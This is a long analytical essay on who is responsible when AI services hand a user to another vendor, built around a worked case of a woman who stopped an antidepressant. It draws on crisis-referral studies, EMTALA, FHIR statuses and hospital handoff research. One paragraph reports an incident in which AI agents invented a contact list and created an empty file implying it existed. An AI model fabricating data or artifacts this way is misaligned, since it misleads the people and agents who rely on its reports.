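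One case shows how much work a handoff to an outside service can take. After a user's first questionnaire, clinicians tried repeatedly to reach the user and failed. A month later, the user triggered another alert and replied by text, describing current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The clinician could not reach the user's emergency contact and called the county crisis service, which arranged for local police to visit. The user denied any intent to die and received information about local services, and the crisis service later followed up. The sender learned that the receiver had found the user, which it would not have learned by only giving the user a hotline number.

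Glasner and colleagues did not compare these calls with simply showing a phone number, so their study cannot show whether the calls got more people into care. A randomised trial could test this. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock ran a related trial before today's chatbots existed, described in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*. They randomly assigned users of the mental health app Koko to evaluate a brief automated intervention meant to increase the use of crisis services. Koko offers peer support and crisis triage, and some of its users come directly from social networks, as *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* describes. AI vendors could run the same kind of trial by varying how the chatbot makes the referral and asking users afterwards whether they got through.

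None of these studies measures what happens to users when one vendor's AI system hands them to another's. Sona is the closest comparison, but it involved handoffs to human clinicians who worked for the same service as the chatbot.

### What state laws require of the sender

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs. Operators must have and publish a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referral notices they issued. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to a crisis service.

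Neither law, as enacted, requires the operator to check whether the user reached the service. California's annual report will include the number of referrals sent, which a company could report without knowing whether anyone called.

The laws would probably not have helped in the worked case. The woman mentioned sleeplessness and stopping a medicine, but not suicide, so the duty to refer would not have applied. Vendor C's booking agent is also unlikely to count as a companion chatbot.

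### Users who do not want a referral

A closer handoff could drive away the people it is meant to help. Saltz and Leibowicz say that some people avoid crisis lines because they fear a police visit or involuntary hospitalisation. If they expect a chatbot to bring in other people, they may stop telling it how they feel. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists some users' preference for talking to AI as an open challenge in designing handoffs.

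The Sona study gives some reason to think that contact from a person need not end a user's relationship with the chatbot. Of the 56 people in the first group whom clinicians never reached, 48 had at least one more conversation with the chatbot. In the second group, 55 of 99 did. In interviews, users whom clinicians had contacted said they appreciated it, and one said they respected the app more because of it. But Glasner and colleagues interviewed only seven people, all of whom had agreed to take part in a study. People who would be most upset by such a call may never have signed up.

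The interviews also suggest how to make a closer handoff more acceptable. Several users were surprised by the call even though the app had told them it might happen, and one wanted a page about it at sign-up, separate from the terms of service. Another was uncomfortable giving emergency contacts to a stranger on the phone.

A vendor could therefore explain the handoff in advance, ask before connecting the user to someone, and keep talking to her if she declines. The next time she opens the app, it could also ask whether she got through. Many of the Sona users who weren't reached by phone came back, so this question would have found some of them.

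## When responsibility passes from sender to receiver

For a referral to work, the sender must send the request, the request must reach the receiver, the receiver must agree to take on the user, and someone must start helping her. These four events are easy to confuse because software can report the first two within a second, and a message such as "referral received" sounds like a promise of help.

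Responsibility could move at any of the four points. If it moved on sending, vendor A would stop being responsible for the woman in the worked case as soon as it sent its request, even if nobody at vendor B opened it. Esquivel and colleagues report that about 7% of electronic referrals at their own institution had no follow-up action from a specialist after 30 days. Under that rule, the referring doctors would have had no duty to notice the lack of follow-up. Moving responsibility on receipt is little better, since an automatic acknowledgement shows only that a message arrived. Waiting until the receiver acts would keep vendor A responsible for too long, because it would still answer for the woman after vendor B had agreed to help her, even though it could not see her conversations with B.

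Acceptance is the best of the four because it is the first moment when both sides know who is responsible for her. So the sender should keep responsibility until the receiver accepts it. Medicine has good precedents for this rule, but they also show that "accept" has to mean more than it does in most software.

The rule applies only where responsibility is meant to move. Esquivel and colleagues distinguish a referral, which transfers responsibility for some aspect of a patient's care, from a consultation, in which a doctor asks for a colleague's opinion without handing over the patient. An assistant that calls another vendor's system behind the scenes and then answers the user itself is closer to the doctor in a consultation, so the assistant's vendor should stay responsible throughout.

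### The gap after a hospital acknowledges a referral

In England, months can pass between a hospital's acknowledgement of a referral and the patient's first appointment. About 6.2 million people were waiting for treatment in July 2025, and only 61.3% of open referrals were within the 18-week national standard. Jerjes and Majeed (2026), in *The Active Waiting Standard*, argue that nobody is clearly responsible for the patient's care during this time. Patients often assume that the hospital took over when it accepted the referral, but in practice it has not assessed them or taken on meaningful clinical responsibility. A patient who gets worse may not know whether to go back to her GP, chase the hospital or put up with it.

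Jerjes and Majeed propose that every waiting patient have a "Named Guardian", usually the GP who made the referral. The guardian stays contactable and keeps responsibility until the receiving service confirms it has taken over. The guardian also records the patient's initial condition, checks on them at set intervals and agrees in advance what should trigger urgent action. For someone waiting with a moderate mental health problem, the example schedule sets contacts for weeks 1, 3 and 6, and any suicidal thoughts trigger action at once.

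Jerjes and Majeed trace the principle behind the proposal to *Good Medical Practice*, the professional standards that the General Medical Council sets for doctors in the UK. By their account, doctors are already expected under these standards to be clear about who is responsible for which part of a patient's care, and to make sure at each transition that the next clinician has accepted responsibility. The proposal adds a named person and a procedure.

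It also puts the moment of transfer later than many people would. A hospital can accept a referral onto its waiting list without having taken over the patient's care. Similarly, in an AI handoff, vendor B has to confirm that it has taken responsibility for the woman, not just agree to process a request.

The obvious objection to organised check-ins is workload, since GPs in England already provided a record 383.3 million appointments in the year to June 2025. Jerjes and Majeed reply that much of the work happens anyway, in repeated calls for reassurance and improvised requests for specialist advice. Check-ins might also catch problems earlier, prevent some crises and make the first specialist appointment more useful. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it, and their article is an opinion piece without trial results. They recommend starting with pilots in one or two busy specialties, which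 would have to measure whether the check-ins save more work than they create.

### An American law that requires agreement before transfer

The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) has been a legal version of the rule in American emergency medicine since the 1980s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EMTALA* (2010), Congress passed the act amid reports that hospitals were sending away critically ill patients without stabilising them and refusing to admit uninsured women in labour to delivery rooms.

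The sending hospital's duties come in a fixed order. Under the statute, which appears on the Social Security Administration's *Examination and Treatment for Emergency Medical Conditions and Women in Labor*, a hospital with an emergency department must first examine anyone who comes and asks for help. If it finds an emergency condition, it must either stabilise the patient with the staff and facilities it has or arrange an appropriate transfer. "Stabilised" means that the condition is unlikely to get materially worse during the move. Before that point, the hospital may transfer her only if she asks for it in writing after hearing the risks, or if a doctor certifies that the expected benefits outweigh them. (When no doctor is present, another qualified person can sign after consulting one.)

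Even then, the receiving hospital must have space and qualified staff and have agreed to accept and treat her. The sending hospital must keep reducing the risk to her in the meantime, provide suitable transport and send all available records about the emergency. The regulation that implements the law, eCFR's *Special responsibilities of Medicare hospitals in emergency cases*, also requires it to send any later test results as soon as practicable.

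The receiver has duties too. A hospital with specialised facilities, such as a burns unit, may not refuse a patient who needs them if it has the capacity to treat her. The regulation defines capacity partly by past practice, so a hospital that has often exceeded its official limit cannot easily call itself full. Under a related rule in the eCFR, a hospital must tell the authorities when it has reason to believe that another hospital improperly sent it an unstable patient. This duty is especially useful because the receiver is often the first to see that something went wrong. Both hospitals must keep records of the transfer for five years.

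EMTALA also covers a form of signposting, because its definition of "transfer" includes discharging a patient at the direction of hospital staff. A hospital therefore cannot avoid the rules by telling an unstable patient to find another hospital herself. The statute sets fines for negligent violations at up to $50,000 each, and a hospital can also lose its Medicare agreement.

None of this binds a chatbot, and EMTALA covers only emergencies. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the law requires a hospital to stabilise only the conditions it detects, a gap that matters for the worked case. Still, vendor A could have followed the same order. It could have asked the woman when she stopped her medicine and how she had felt since, and urged her to contact whoever prescribed it. It would have looked for a sleep coach only after that, and waited for vendor B to agree before handing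 her over.

### How FHIR records acceptance

If responsibility depends on acceptance, both companies need a shared record of that acceptance. Health care already has a format for this in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from the organisation HL7 for exchanging health data as structured records called resources. A referral normally uses two resources.

The ServiceRequest holds the referral. According to HL7, its status can be draft, active, on hold, revoked or completed, none of which shows whether the receiver agreed to the referral. The Task records what the receiver does about the request. HL7 Australia's *AU eRequesting Workflow Guidance* describes this division for diagnostic tests, where the sender creates the ServiceRequest and the receiver reports progress through the Task.

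The Task's statuses separate events that people confuse. In HL7's definitions, "requested" means someone is seeking action, and "received" means a potential performer has claimed the task and is deciding whether to do it. "Accepted" means the performer has agreed to do the task but has not started, and "rejected" means it declined before doing anything. A task that goes ahead is "in progress" until it is "completed" or "failed". The A2A protocol has no separate state for acceptance, so a task can go straight from "submitted" to "working".

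HL7 illustrates the statuses with an urgent referral that has a four-day limit. Clinic B rejects it because it cannot see the patient in time. The doctor sends a new Task to clinic C, which accepts and books an appointment, but the patient loses his transport and the doctor has to cancel. Clinic D, closer to the patient's home, then accepts, sees him and completes the referral after a follow-up visit. At each point the doctor can see whether any clinic has agreed to treat the patient, which the woman's vendors could not see in her case.

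Two further conventions make the record more trustworthy. Under UMZH Connect, a Swiss guide to using FHIR, only the receiver can change a Task's status, so a sender cannot mark its own referral as accepted. In FHIR Chat's *Service Request status vs Service status* (2022), Lloyd McKenzie explains that the ServiceRequest should stay active until all relevant tasks are complete and the requester is satisfied. This keeps the receiver from closing the whole referral by declaring its own part finished, which staff could do on the North Carolina social-care platform.

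Each Task also has an owner, which HL7's *Resource Task* defines as the party responsible for managing its execution. A Task can have only one owner at a time, and HL7 turned down a proposal to allow several. The current version of FHIR, Release 5, removed devices, which include software, from the list of possible owners. An AI agent can therefore request a task, but a person, team or organisation has to own it. This restriction is sensible in the worked case because it would make vendor B the recorded owner instead of its sleep coach.

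But the owner of a task is not necessarily responsible for the patient. The Swiss guide, UMZH Connect, lists the receiver as owner as soon as the sender makes the request, before the receiver has agreed to it. If the receiver needs more information, ownership goes back to the sender until the sender supplies it. An investigator who looked only at the owner field could conclude that vendor B had taken responsibility for the woman when it had not yet answered the request. Even the status "accepted" shows only that the receiver will carry out the task. Vendor C could accept a booking without taking any responsibility for the woman's symptoms, so vendors would need to agree separately on what acceptance covers.

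### Passing authority between AI agents

The most detailed proposal for AI agents is *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026). They argue that besides splitting up a task, the delegating agent has to transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and limits and some basis for trust.

In one example, agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the job to C. A has no contract with C, so it cannot check C's work or hold C to account directly. B therefore has to check C's work and send A signed evidence of the check along with its own result. No agent can excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor, so if C fails, A holds B responsible under their agreement, and B holds C responsible under its own agreement with C.

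Under the acceptance rule, a doctor stops being responsible for the part of a patient's care that a specialist accepts, but in this framework B stays accountable to A for everything it hands on. The two rules are compatible if vendors distinguish between transferring a user and delegating a task. Vendor A was transferring the woman to vendor B, so A's responsibility should end when B accepts her. Vendor B was only delegating a booking to vendor C, so B should stay responsible for her while C makes it.

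In a long chain, each agent may carry out a harmless-looking instruction without considering where it came from. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take full responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask the human user for renewed authority. At a firebreak between B and C, vendor B would have had to guarantee the booking or ask the woman for approval before sending her on.

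They also warn against putting a person in the chain merely to absorb blame, without real control over the outcome. The Named Guardian could be put at the same risk. A GP who cannot speed up a hospital appointment should be responsible for watching over the patient during the wait, but not for how long it lasts.

The framework exists only as a design, and it relies on contracts between each pair of agents, which the three vendors in the worked case do not have. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews how other fields define accountability and finds some common elements: someone who gives an account, someone entitled to ask for it, a defined matter that it covers, and consequences if it is not good enough. If vendor B sent an "accepted" message, vendor A would know that B had taken responsibility for the woman. Without an agreement, A would not be entitled to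 an explanation if B then lost track of her.

### A state table for the worked case

The table below applies the rule to both handoffs. The time limits are only examples, and a real service would set them according to the danger to the user.

| State | FHIR Task status | Responsible for the woman | Time limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has asked B to take her on | Requested | A | 1 minute | A tells her B has not answered and offers another service |
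| B is deciding | Received | A | 10 minutes | A withdraws the request and offers another service |
| B has declined | Rejected | A | Immediate | A tells her and suggests her doctor or a pharmacist |
| B has accepted her | Accepted | B | 1 hour to start | B's staff contact her |
| B is coaching her | In progress | B | 2 days without contact | B's staff contact her |
| B has asked C to book an appointment | Requested | B | 1 hour | B tries another booking service |
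| C has agreed to book | Accepted | B | 1 working day | B's staff call her and arrange the appointment themselves |
| C has confirmed the appointment | Completed | B | 1 day after the appointment | B asks whether the clinic saw her |

B's responsibility ends when the clinic confirms that it has taken her on. A FHIR Task can store the time limits in its field for the period in which the sender wants it done, but the company responsible for the user at the time should monitor them. If C's agent crashes, C may never report that it failed to book, but B can notice that a working day has passed without a confirmation.

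In the worked case, this would have led one of B's staff to phone the woman after the booking got no response. That might not have prevented the withdrawal reaction, since B still didn't know about the antidepressant. But the caller might have asked about her medicines, and she would at least have known that she had no appointment.

### If the user refuses the handoff

Suppose the woman tells vendor A that she doesn't want a sleep coach. No receiver has accepted her, so the rule, taken literally, keeps A responsible for her. A cannot fulfil that duty, because it can neither make her go nor treat her itself.

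EMTALA sets a reasonable limit on the sender's responsibility. A hospital meets its duty if the patient refuses a transfer after the hospital has offered it and explained the risks and benefits. The hospital must take all reasonable steps to get her refusal and her reasons in writing, and the medical record must describe the transfer she turned down.

Vendor A could do much the same in a chat. It would explain why it suggested outside help, record why she refused and offer something else. Her reasons matter because she might object to another chatbot but be glad to phone a pharmacist. A would remain responsible for its own advice and for responding if she came back feeling worse, but not for treatment she declined.

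A user who ignores a link has not refused in this sense, since she may not have understood the risk. Vendors would have reason to count silence as refusal because it would end their responsibility with little effort. The record should therefore show what the system told her and what she answered.

### If no receiver answers

The rule matters most here because it prevents a user from being left with no one responsible. But it could also leave a sender responsible indefinitely for someone it cannot help, just because every other service is full or unresponsive.

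Tomašev and colleagues suggest planning for this before the handoff. The agreement could name a backup agent that takes over automatically if the first one misses a deadline. If a failure is reversible, the system can pass the task to another agent, but if it could do serious and lasting harm, the system should stop or hand the task to a human. They also warn that agents could pass a task back and forth between barely qualified receivers, and propose a waiting period or higher fees for repeated attempts. A waiting period would serve a user in danger poorly, so it would be better to allow only one or two attempts before a person steps in.

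EMTALA solves part of the problem on the receiving side by forbidding specialised hospitals to refuse transfers when they have capacity. AI services have no equivalent duty, and a general duty to accept users would be hard to justify for a sleep coach. A narrower duty could work in an app store or marketplace, where the owner could require services that advertise help with a problem to respond to requests about it, even if only to decline.

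Vendors might also avoid the rule by signposting more. When a vendor only gives a user a phone number, nobody has accepted the user. If vendors were responsible after an attempted transfer but not after giving out a number, they would have a reason to give out numbers instead. After signposting, the sender should therefore still have a small duty to tell the user plainly that nobody has taken over yet, and to follow up when they return.

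### If the receiver accepts automatically

The hardest case for the rule is a receiver that accepts everyone. Vendor B's sleep coach probably works this way, since most chatbots start talking to anyone who opens them. FHIR has a status, "ready", that replaces the steps from requested to accepted when the parties assume acceptance. UMZH Connect lets receivers skip explicit acceptance in flows that the parties have agreed on in advance. HL7 also describes a simpler way to send a request without any Task, but recommends it only where the receiver does not need to negotiate or refuse.

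Automatic acceptance is harmless for a routine blood test, because the laboratory and the clinic agreed long ago on what the laboratory can do, but it is much riskier when the user's problem could be almost anything. AI agents may also be reluctant to reject or challenge a request because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, their training has made them eager to please and to follow instructions.

EMTALA shows how to fix the rule. It requires the receiving hospital to agree to the transfer and to have space and qualified staff. When a service accepts a user it cannot help, the sender should remain responsible if it knew, or could easily have found out, that the service was unsuitable. Whether the sender would also be legally liable for a careless referral is a separate question. A receiver that discovers the mismatch later should say so and keep looking after the user until someone else accepts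 her.

The receiver could be required to name the problem it is accepting. Vendor B might confirm that it was taking on "poor sleep, no medicines mentioned". Vendor A could compare this with what the woman had told it and see that the antidepressant was missing. If A let the handoff go ahead anyway, B would be responsible for coaching her on sleep, and A would still be responsible for the danger that it knew about and B did not.

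## What information should travel with the user

Vendor A's summary in the worked case left out information, which is the most obvious way for a handoff message to fail, but the receiving system can also misread information that is included. If A had entered "none" in a field called "current medicines", the entry would have been true, because the woman had stopped taking her antidepressant. But B would probably have concluded that no medicine was involved.

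A sender can also pass on too much. If A had forwarded the whole chat, B would have learned about the antidepressant, but also about anything she had said about her marriage or her job. B could then have sent all of it to vendor C's booking agent, which needed little more than the kind of appointment and a way to reach her.

### What structured handoffs achieve in hospitals

The best evidence on handoff messages comes from hospital wards, where doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift. The most studied format is I-PASS, named after its five elements:

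- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is.
- **Patient summary:** what has happened so far and what the plan is.
- **Action list:** what the next doctor has to do.
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans:** what might go wrong and what to do then.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the next doctor repeats the main points back.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports the main test of I-PASS, in nine hospitals that train children's doctors. The researchers compared 10,740 admissions before and after the doctors adopted the format. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if the handoffs caused the improvement. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

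The study had no control group, and the hospitals introduced workshops, observation and a publicity campaign along with the format, so the effect of the format alone is unknown. The doctors' written handoffs listed medicines more often after the change, but medication errors did not fall, as *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an evidence review for the US government's health care research agency (AHRQ), points out. Many medication errors in hospitals, such as a wrong dose, may have little to do with handoffs, but the result gives no direct support for the idea that a medicines field would have protected the woman in the worked case.

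Many of the same researchers later took I-PASS to 32 hospitals and to other specialties, mainly adult internal medicine. In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) report that the share of observed handoffs with all five elements rose from 20% to 66% for spoken handoffs and from 10% to 74% for written ones. Harm that doctors attributed to bad handoffs fell by 47%. This is weaker evidence than the error counts in the first study because it relies on surveys of the doctors who had received the training. Several of the researchers held equity in a company that trains hospitals in handoffs, although statisticians with no ties to the company analysed the data.

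Independent results are less encouraging. AHRQ found only two randomised trials of I-PASS, and neither showed a significant effect on patients' outcomes. In one, doctors in six Argentine children's intensive care units included much more of the required information, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days both with and without the programme. In the other, according to PSNet's *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness*, staff felt better prepared for their shifts, but the researchers found no link with shorter stays or less time on a ventilator.

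*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern after bone and joint surgery. Eight of nine handoff elements improved and were still better 18 months later, but readmissions did not change significantly. Four studies in a wider review, *Physician inpatient handoffs* (2024), measured deaths, and none found a significant improvement.

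AHRQ still rates the evidence for I-PASS as moderate, partly because a missed detail will rarely change length of stay or readmission. A required structure seems to reliably get more information into the message, and it probably prevents some errors. However, the review covers only handoffs within one hospital unit, where doctors share a patient record and can usually find each other to ask a question. Vendors A and B share no record, so a structured message might matter more between them, but no study has tested that.

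### What incomplete referral letters cost

Referral letters are closer to the worked case because the sender and receiver often work in different places. *Improving the Referral Process, Timeliness, Effectiveness, and Equity of Access* (Nabelsi, Lévesque-Chouinard and colleagues, 2019) cites a Canadian survey which found that the reason for referral was unclear in 51% of referrals. It also cites research in which the parents of 38% of child patients had to carry information from one doctor to another, and most were uncomfortable doing so. In the worked case, the woman would have had to carry the information herself, without knowing what A had left out.

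In *Referral letters to pediatric rheumatology*, Rydz, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of missing information in referrals to a Canadian clinic for children with joint and immune diseases. They checked 447 letters for eight items, including symptoms, examination findings, test results and medicines. The clinic had to ask for more information about 67 of the letters (15%), which delayed the decision on how soon to see the child by a median of seven days. Four children were never assessed because the information did not arrive.

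Among the children who turned out to have inflammatory arthritis, the median time to a first visit was 88 days if the letter had held up the decision and 46 days if it had not. The delay in the decision was much too short to explain that 42-day gap, though the slower group had only 12 children. Rydz and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap, but they suggest that the doctors' replies may not have conveyed any urgency.

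Some items affected delays much more than others. A letter without a joint and muscle examination had nearly six times the odds of a delay, while some very short letters caused no delay because they named a specific suspected disease. Of all the letters, 94% described symptoms and only 43% listed current medicines, but leaving out the medicines did not affect how quickly the clinic decided.

Receivers ask for missing information when they can't make their own decision without it, and the clinic could set a date without a list of medicines. Likewise, in the worked case, Vendor B's sleep coach could start coaching with just a symptom and a request, so nothing would have prompted it to ask for more. The sender therefore has to know which facts could make the receiver's usual help unsafe.

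### When two companies read the same field differently

A structured form prevents many omissions, but it cannot guarantee that both sides understand the answers in the same way. Reid and colleagues call this problem semantic divergence. Agents from two organisations can use the same field label, such as "deadline" or "authorised", to mean different things. Neither system reports an error, because the message is valid and each agent acts correctly on its own reading. Reid and colleagues add that a hostile agent could exploit the difference.

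The booking in the worked case could have failed this way. C's agent might have used "confirmed" to mean that the clinic had received the request, while B took it to mean that the woman had a time and a place. "Urgent" could likewise mean tomorrow to one company and within two weeks to another.

Reid and colleagues propose controls in both the agreement between companies and the infrastructure they share. Under the agreement, the companies would define important terms, test their agents together and decide in advance whose interpretation applies in a dispute. The infrastructure would reject messages that do not fit a common format and provide a place to run the joint tests. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that companies could still interpret the same message field differently, even with an enforced format.

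Joint tests are probably the most useful of these, because people seldom notice that they define a word differently until something goes wrong. But all these controls require the companies to have an agreement or a common platform, and the three vendors have neither. Their best substitute is a published standard. FHIR defines its statuses publicly, so two companies with no prior contact can at least look up what "accepted" means.

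### What happens to information between AI agents

Most measurements of information loss between AI agents come from systems built by a single team. Cemri and colleagues (2025) traced about one in three failures in the systems they studied to miscoordination. According to Reid and colleagues, some agents in that study also failed to ask for clarification, drifted away from the task or acted against their own stated reasoning. Cemri and colleagues attribute such failures to agents that do not model what information the other agents have or need. Reid and colleagues expect more of these failures between organisations, where nobody designed or tested the agents to work together.

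Barrak studied a chain of three agents in which the first made a plan, the second carried it out and the third criticised the result. Reid and colleagues report that a flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and that the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In the worked case, this would make A's summary the most important message in the chain.

Agents can also add false information. In mid-2025, four AI agents from several companies were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. The agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed and spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Those models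 are now old, and one incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show why a handoff message should include the source of each fact. "Has no medical conditions" is more reliable if the user said it than if a model inferred it from her silence.

Sending the full conversation avoids the omissions of a summary, but Reid and colleagues give two reasons for caution. Models can lose track of important details in very long texts. They are also poor at keeping one person's information from another, since developers mostly train them to serve a single user. Reid and colleagues cite a test by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarised meetings with several participants and leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it. Newer models may do better, but B's system could not tell which parts of a forwarded chat A had meant to share.

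### How losses add up over several handoffs

Small losses accumulate quickly across handoffs. If each handoff keeps a fixed share *r* of the relevant facts and nobody restores a lost one, the share left after *n* handoffs is *r*ⁿ.

| Share kept at each handoff | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |

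The average can also hide the risk of losing the one fact that matters. If each of ten relevant facts independently has a 95% chance of surviving each handoff, the chance that all ten survive two handoffs is about 36%.

Real losses are correlated, though. A system that has classified the woman's problem as poor sleep habits will tend to leave out all medical information, so the handoff could omit her medicine, her diagnosis and her doctor's name together. Different vendors' models may also make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, compared more than 350 language models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That result concerns test questions, but models could plausibly also tend to omit the same information from a handoff.

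If every system drops the same kinds of facts, the table underestimates the average share that survives. Facts that survive the first summary will tend to survive the second, so a chain that keeps 80% at the first handoff might still have nearly 80% after four. But every user would then lose the same kinds of facts. A vendor could report that its summaries keep 80% of relevant facts even if they almost never mention that someone has just stopped a medicine. Measuring how often each kind of critical fact gets through would be more useful.

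### Whether to pass on safety flags

A safety flag is a short marker that signals that the receiving system should treat a user with extra care, for example because she is probably under 18 or has talked about harming herself. The case for passing flags on is that the receiver otherwise has no information about the user. Even if the woman had told A she was having suicidal thoughts, B's coach would still have opened with questions about caffeine and bedtimes.

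One problem is false flags. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users is at serious risk of self-harm, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so about 92% of the flags would be wrong. Within A's app, a falsely flagged user might see an unnecessary message about a crisis line. If A passes the flag on, other companies could refuse to serve her or treat her as unstable, and she might never find out why.

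Flags also last longer than the situations they describe. Without an expiry date, something a user said on one bad night could follow them for years. And people who learn that what they say is passed on may stop saying it, a risk that Saltz and Leibowicz raised about chatbots that bring in other people. Both the system handing off the user and the one receiving them would then know less.

These objections are strong against a permanent label such as "suicide risk: high", but weaker against a dated statement of what the user said, sent only to a receiver that can act on it. If she mentioned suicidal thoughts that evening, B's coach should receive that statement. C's booking agent doesn't need it, because it can do its job if B marks the appointment as needed within two days. A should also tell the user that it is passing the statement on, unless telling her first would be dangerous in an emergency.

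Age is an easier case, and California has already written rules for it. AB 1043, as enacted in October 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies that provide operating systems, such as Apple and Google, will have to ask for the user's age or date of birth when someone sets up an account on a device. App developers must request an age signal when the user downloads and launches their apps, and the signal gives one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. For devices set up before 2027, operating system providers have until 1 July 2027 to offer a way to enter the age.

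The law deals with several of the problems above. The signal contains an age bracket instead of a birth date, and developers may not share it with third parties for purposes the law does not require. A developer that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age range, so it cannot later claim that it didn't know. If it has clear and convincing information of its own that the bracket is wrong, it must rely on that information instead. But the law does not require anyone to check the age entered at setup, and a parent's tablet will send the adult bracket even when a child is using it.

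AB 1043 also avoids a chain of handoffs by having each app get the signal directly from the operating system. If A and B both have apps on the woman's phone, B doesn't need to rely on A's message for her age bracket. But a booking agent that runs only on C's servers would probably get no signal, so B would have to decide whether C needed one. This design would not work for self-harm risk, because no operating system holds that information and few people would want one to.

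### A minimum message for the worked case

The message below adapts the I-PASS elements to vendor A's handoff to vendor B. In this example, A has already asked the woman a few questions, and she has agreed to share her answers.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, in the user's words | "I stopped my antidepressant and I can't sleep" | Keeps the link between the two facts, which a summary might drop |
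| Task | Help with sleep; no advice on medicines | Sets the limits of what B is taking on |
| Medicines taken now | None | Must not stand in for the next field |
| Medicines stopped or changed recently | Antidepressant, stopped nine days ago; name and dose not known | Tells B that poor sleep habits may not be the cause |
| Urgency | Should speak to her prescriber or a pharmacist within a day | Gives a time instead of a word such as "urgent" |
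| What could go wrong | If she feels worse or has new symptoms, stop coaching and have a person contact her; if she mentions suicide, connect her to a crisis line | Gives B a plan before it needs one |
| Already done | A advised her to call her prescriber; she has not called yet | Lets B follow up on the call |
| Age bracket | 18 or over | Is enough for B to choose the right version of its service |
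| Source and time | User's own statements, this evening; urgency judged by A's system | Separates what she said from what A inferred |
| Permission | B may use this for sleep coaching; ask her before sending it on | Stops the details from reaching C by default |
| Contact for questions | An address at A that a person monitors | Lets B ask about gaps |

Each field needs separate answers for "none", "not asked" and "asked, but the user doesn't know or won't say", so that an empty field is never read as "no". FHIR already has codes for these distinctions. The software should not let a language model guess an answer just to complete the form. If A has not asked about medicines, B should ask before it starts coaching. How far the woman may withhold a fact that affects her safety is a question of consent. A also needs a legal ground for sending health details to another company.

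When B accepts a user, it should repeat the main points back, as the receiving doctor does in I-PASS, for example "poor sleep after stopping an antidepressant, prescriber not yet contacted". Software can restate the points fluently without acting on them, so A should also check that B accepts users in this situation.

B can send C a much shorter message with the type of appointment, the latest acceptable date, her contact details and whom to tell if the booking fails. The clinic may need to know about the antidepressant, but the booking agent does not. Reid and colleagues describe a technique in which an agent handles only a placeholder and a trusted system fills in the real data after checking who may see it. Here, C's agent could attach a reference to a medical note that only the clinic's staff can open.

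The main objection to the form is that completing it would be an effort for a tired user. But A's system can fill in most of the eleven fields from the conversation, and would need to ask her perhaps three questions: what she stopped and when, how she has felt since, and whether she has told her prescriber. Nearly all the fields would be unnecessary for a user who only wants a recipe app, so vendors should require the full form only where a missing fact could make the receiver's help dangerous.

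Vendors could test such a form before real users depend on it by simulating conversations in which the user mentions a stopped medicine once, in passing. They could then count how often the fact reaches B, how often B restates it correctly, and how often it reaches C when it shouldn't.

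## How consent can be written so that machines can follow it

The permission field in the handoff message above reads "B may use this for sleep coaching; ask her before sending it on". A person would understand that, but vendor B's software would need the field to specify exactly which data "this" covers, which uses count as sleep coaching and when the permission ends. FHIR has a resource called Consent for writing such details as rules.

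### The FHIR Consent resource

HL7's *Resource Consent* describes the current version of the Consent resource, in FHIR Release 5. A Consent can be as simple as a scan of a signed form, or it can hold rules that software evaluates each time someone asks for data. HL7 intends it for consent to data sharing, treatment and research, but has fully modelled only data sharing.

The record can name four parties. The grantor gives the permission and is usually the patient. The grantee agrees to comply with it. The manager looks after the consent record from signing to revocation, and the controller enforces it when a request comes in. (In data-protection law, "controller" means something else: the party that decides why and how personal data is used.)

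The rules begin with a base decision, either "permit" or "deny". Exceptions to it are called provisions, and a provision can contain further exceptions. Each level reverses the one above. If the base decision is "deny", a first-level provision permits something, and a provision inside that one denies part of it again. Five kinds of field determine when a provision applies:

| Field | What it limits | Example |
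|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who wants the data | A named clinic, or a device such as an AI system |
| Purpose | Why they want it | Treatment, payment or marketing |
| Security label | How sensitive the data is | Restricted |
| Data | Which records the provision covers | Everything one doctor wrote |
| Period | When the provision applies | The year 2027 |

Other fields select data by type, medical code or the dates it describes. A request must match every field used in the provision, but if a field lists several values, matching one of them is enough.

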